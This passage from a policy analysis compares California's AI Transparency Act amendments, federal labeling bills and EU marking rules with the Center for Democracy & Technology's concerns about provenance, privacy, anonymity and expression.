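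Provenance records may also be weaker evidence than EPIC's argument needs, and Villegas Bravo concedes that building trust in the infrastructure is very difficult under current standards. The World Privacy Forum describes researchers who attached valid C2PA signatures to forged images, including driver's licenses and pregnancy tests. One of C2PA's drafters replied that most such tests exposed faults in particular products, not in the specifications. But Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the specifications themselves fall short. Their independent security review included a formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. A mandate based on the current standard could therefore expose honest creators while giving courts records that a skilled forger can fake.

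## How do US disclosure proposals compare with what CDT has asked for?

In its 2023 comments, CDT praised one provenance bill by name, the bipartisan Deepfake Task Force Act, which would not have required anyone to mark content. The bill would have set up a group of government and outside experts to study whether provenance standards were feasible and what obstacles they faced. It would also have given federal agencies a formal way to coordinate a strategy against digital forgeries. CDT's praise is consistent with its preference for voluntary tools, but it doesn't show which requirements CDT would accept.

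CDT has no known public position on the federal COPIED Act or AI Labeling Act, California's AI Transparency Act and related bills, the EU's marking rules, or New York's Stop Deepfakes Act, which would require provenance data on synthetic content. The lack of a known position is not evidence that CDT supports or opposes any of them.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the state's law, cites a 2024 CDT survey as evidence of harm. In the survey, 40% of students knew of deepfakes being shared at school, some of them sexual. The analysis does not list CDT among the bill's supporters or opponents.

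### What California requires

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024 and expanded it in 2025 with AB 853. The first duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Less than two months later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote the duties of AI developers, and AB 2713, which revised those of large platforms. The act covers images, video and audio but not text, according to *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

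| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | AI developers | Put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated content and offer a free tool that reads it |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly remove it |
| January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer models that fail the hidden disclosure rule |
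| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users include a hidden disclosure in what they record |

The hidden disclosure must name the developer, the AI system and its version, and give the time and a unique identifier. It can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. SB 1000 requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible (CalMatters, 2026). Users of an AI tool can't decline it. This is close to CDT's 2023 request that developers commit to watermarking their output, except that California made it compulsory.

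SB 1000 took effect immediately. The original act applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but the law now covers any image, video or audio generator that the public can use in California. CDT worried about creators who lack the resources to use provenance tools, and small developers now face a similar problem. In August, Morgan Lewis put the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, so one lasting 30 days could cost $150,000. SB 1000 does reduce developers' work by letting them send users to another company's compatible tool.

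The new law also renames the free "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". This name is more accurate because the tool checks only whether the developer's own system made or altered a file. It ignores "minor modifications" such as cropping, resizing and color changes.

That exception helps people who use AI only to brighten a photograph. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, objected to it, according to the Assembly committee. A crop can change what a picture seems to show, for example by cutting out the police officer a protester is shouting at.

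### The dispute over visible labels

The original act also required developers to give users the option of adding a visible label. SB 1000 removed this requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), but developers can still offer labels.

State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both the original act and SB 1000, argued that visible labels make people assume unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect. TechNet, a technology industry group, called the labeling requirements "unfeasible". CITED wanted to keep the option because a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

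Becker's concern is sound, but it applies to platform labels too, and California will require platforms to display provenance information from January 2027. Until then, most viewers will miss a hidden disclosure unless they check the file. Even afterward, a picture sent by email may have no visible sign of its origin. CDT had asked for tools that ordinary users could understand, and the optional label would have helped.

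### Getting the tools to work together

SB 1000 comes closer to CDT's request for tools that work across platforms because it requires hidden disclosures to follow recognized standards or work with them. Becker pointed out that the earlier laws were mismatched. AB 853 required platforms to read provenance data only if it followed widely adopted standards, but SB 942 did not require developers to use those standards. A developer could therefore have legally used its own format, and platforms would not have had to show viewers anything from it.

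CDT also warned in 2023 against rules that let a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the user all blame one another. California sets deadlines for the businesses in this chain. If a developer learns that an identifiable licensee has altered a system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report what it did. If the licensee has not complied by then, the developer must report it to the state attorney general.

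TechNet complained that this makes developers police their customers. The burden is limited because SB 1000 doesn't require developers to monitor or investigate licensees. But that limit leaves part of the open-model problem unsolved, since someone who anonymously downloads a model and switches off its watermark is not an identifiable licensee. The 2027 rule for download sites should make unmarked models harder to find, though it can't control copies people already have.

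### What happens to personal data

California's protections are strongest when someone checks a file. The verification tool may not reveal personal information found in the content unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, after a warning that copies already in circulation can't be recalled. Developers may not keep or share personal information from the tool's users, or from files they check, beyond what the law strictly requires. SB 1000 also bars developers from demanding more personal information than the law strictly requires as a condition of using their AI systems. Read literally, this could limit compulsory sign-ups, but regulators and courts haven't settled how far it goes.

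The unique identifier is a weaker point. The law does not require it to identify a user, and a random number for each picture would comply, but a developer could still keep a list linking the numbers to accounts.

Assistive technology raises a similar concern. Disability Rights California told the Assembly committee that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of natural speech. Marking their speech as synthetic could misrepresent it and reveal their disability. Becker did not want a full exemption, because people could abuse it to avoid disclosure. The final law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until January 1, 2029. After that, hidden disclosures must state whether the system was designed for that purpose. That information prevents a listener from mistaking the voice for an ordinary deepfake, but it could still reveal the speaker's disability.

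Platforms create a different risk for people who record real events. SB 1000 defines a digital signature as something that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the information. AB 2713 bars large platforms from knowingly removing such signatures where it is technically feasible to keep them (CalMatters, 2026). Under a separate clause, platforms need not keep or display personal information, but that clause refers to their duties to detect and show provenance data, not to the ban on removal. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether a platform could legally delete a signature that names a photographer.

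When platforms lose records during uploads, as they do now, they accidentally protect careless uploaders whom those records could expose. Less of that protection may remain after January 2027, but the fictional filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario could still delete the record herself before uploading her clip. AB 2713 restricts only large platforms, although the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the new laws as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", which sounds like a rule for everyone.

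According to the official summary reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, camera manufacturers must give users the option of a hidden disclosure. Morgan Lewis says manufacturers must enable the disclosures by default. Together, these descriptions suggest that the setting is on until the user turns it off. The rule covers only devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, so it does not exclude people with older cameras. But a photographer in danger would have to know that the setting exists, and WITNESS's filmmaker did not know about such a setting.

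### The California bill that failed

AB 3211, a 2024 bill that did not pass, went further in covering recordings of real events. According to Understanding AI's critical article, *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, the bill would have required details including the time, any parts changed by AI, and the operating system or application used to capture the content. It also called for "maximally indelible" watermarks. The article objected that developers could never be sure of meeting that standard, because a better watermark might appear months after the industry had settled on one.

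The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes other duties that would have made watermarks easier to check. Developers would have had to release free decoders and hire outside experts to test whether attackers could remove or forge the marks. They would then have had to send a yearly summary to the state's Department of Technology, which the committee abbreviates as "CDT". Free decoders would have helped viewers and researchers, but also the attackers Microsoft's researchers warned about. SB 1000 instead lets developers place reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse.

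Industry opinion on AB 3211 was divided. BSA, a software trade group, called the bill "unworkable", partly because of its short deadlines for reporting watermark failures, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*. Three BSA members, OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe, later backed the bill, according to Waters (2024) in *California AI Watermarking Bill Garners OpenAI Support*. OpenAI argued that standards could help people understand where online content came from.

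### The federal bills

The closest federal counterpart to California's law is the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced in June. It would require AI developers to put a conspicuous label and a machine-readable disclosure in AI-generated content. Platforms could not remove the disclosure and would have to tell viewers that marked content is AI-generated. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) cited fake images of President Trump's arrest and scam calls that imitate a relative's voice as reasons for the bill.

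The compulsory visible label is harder to reconcile with CDT's concerns than California's hidden one, because it could spoil the parodies and films that CDT wanted to protect. How often that happened would depend on how the law defined AI-generated content and which trivial cases the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) exempted.

FIRE, a free-speech group, makes a more detailed constitutional argument than CDT did. In *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, FIRE accepts that courts have allowed some compulsory disclosures, such as the country of origin on meat, but argues that this does not justify a blanket rule for all speech made or altered with AI, and that any rule must address a particular harm. FIRE was writing about state bills that apply to speakers, including New York's SB 934. A rule for developers differs in form, but a label the user can't decline still appears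 in the user's own work.

The bill is more flexible about identity. The machine-readable disclosure need not include personal information about the user, though the bill does not forbid developers from adding it. People who share content could choose whether to make extra provenance information available. The bill would also have NIST set up a working group on technical standards within 90 days, the closest any of these measures comes to the continuing process CDT requested in 2024.

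The COPIED Act would direct the Commerce Department to help develop voluntary standards for watermarking, provenance and detection, according to a summary from the sponsors' side, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025). This part of the bill resembles the study CDT praised. Senator Maria Cantwell said the act would put journalists, artists and musicians "back in control of their content". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The COPIED Act’s Copyright Poison Pill* saw some value in NIST's role but argued that new legal liability elsewhere in the bill would damage AI development and online expression.

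A House labeling bill would take effect more slowly. According to S&P Global, the FTC would have two years to write the rules, and the disclosure duties would begin 90 days after the rules took effect. The bill would also direct NIST to develop guidelines for identifying and labeling AI-written text, where watermarks are least reliable.

### How the measures fit CDT's concerns

The comparison below, which is not CDT's own, applies concerns from CDT's 2023 and 2024 filings to California's current law and the Senate's labeling bill.

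| CDT's concern | California's AI Transparency Act | AI Labeling Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty? | AI developers, large platforms, model download sites and, from 2028, camera makers | AI developers and online platforms |
| Can people opt out? | Not from hidden disclosures on AI content; camera users can | Not from visible labels or hidden disclosures on AI content |
| What personal data do the marks record? | No name required, but the unique identifier could be linked to an account, and signatures can identify people | No personal information required, but developers may add it |
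| May unmarked content circulate? | Yes | Real content, yes; someone who knowingly profits from distributing unlabeled AI content could face damages |
| Do tools work together? | Disclosures must work with recognized standards, and large platforms must read them from 2027 | Disclosures must work with standards set by the FTC and a federal working group |

Neither measure requires people to attach a provenance record to a real photograph before posting it, the kind of mandate CDT called "deeply problematic". Both place most of the work on companies. The Senate bill conflicts more with CDT's concern for expression because its visible label is compulsory. California's law raises more concern about anonymity because it also covers cameras and signatures on real recordings.

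### The EU's broader duties

The EU also places duties on people and organizations that publish AI content. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Greenberg Traurig (2026) says such text is exempt only with substantive editorial review and clear accountability, so a quick human check is not enough. AI developers must also mark their output, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gives December 2, 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market. These duties are mandatory, although the accompanying code of practice is voluntary. Three experts who led work on the code called its marking rules "aligned" with California's, but California's AI Transparency Act does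 not require publishers to label deepfakes or text.
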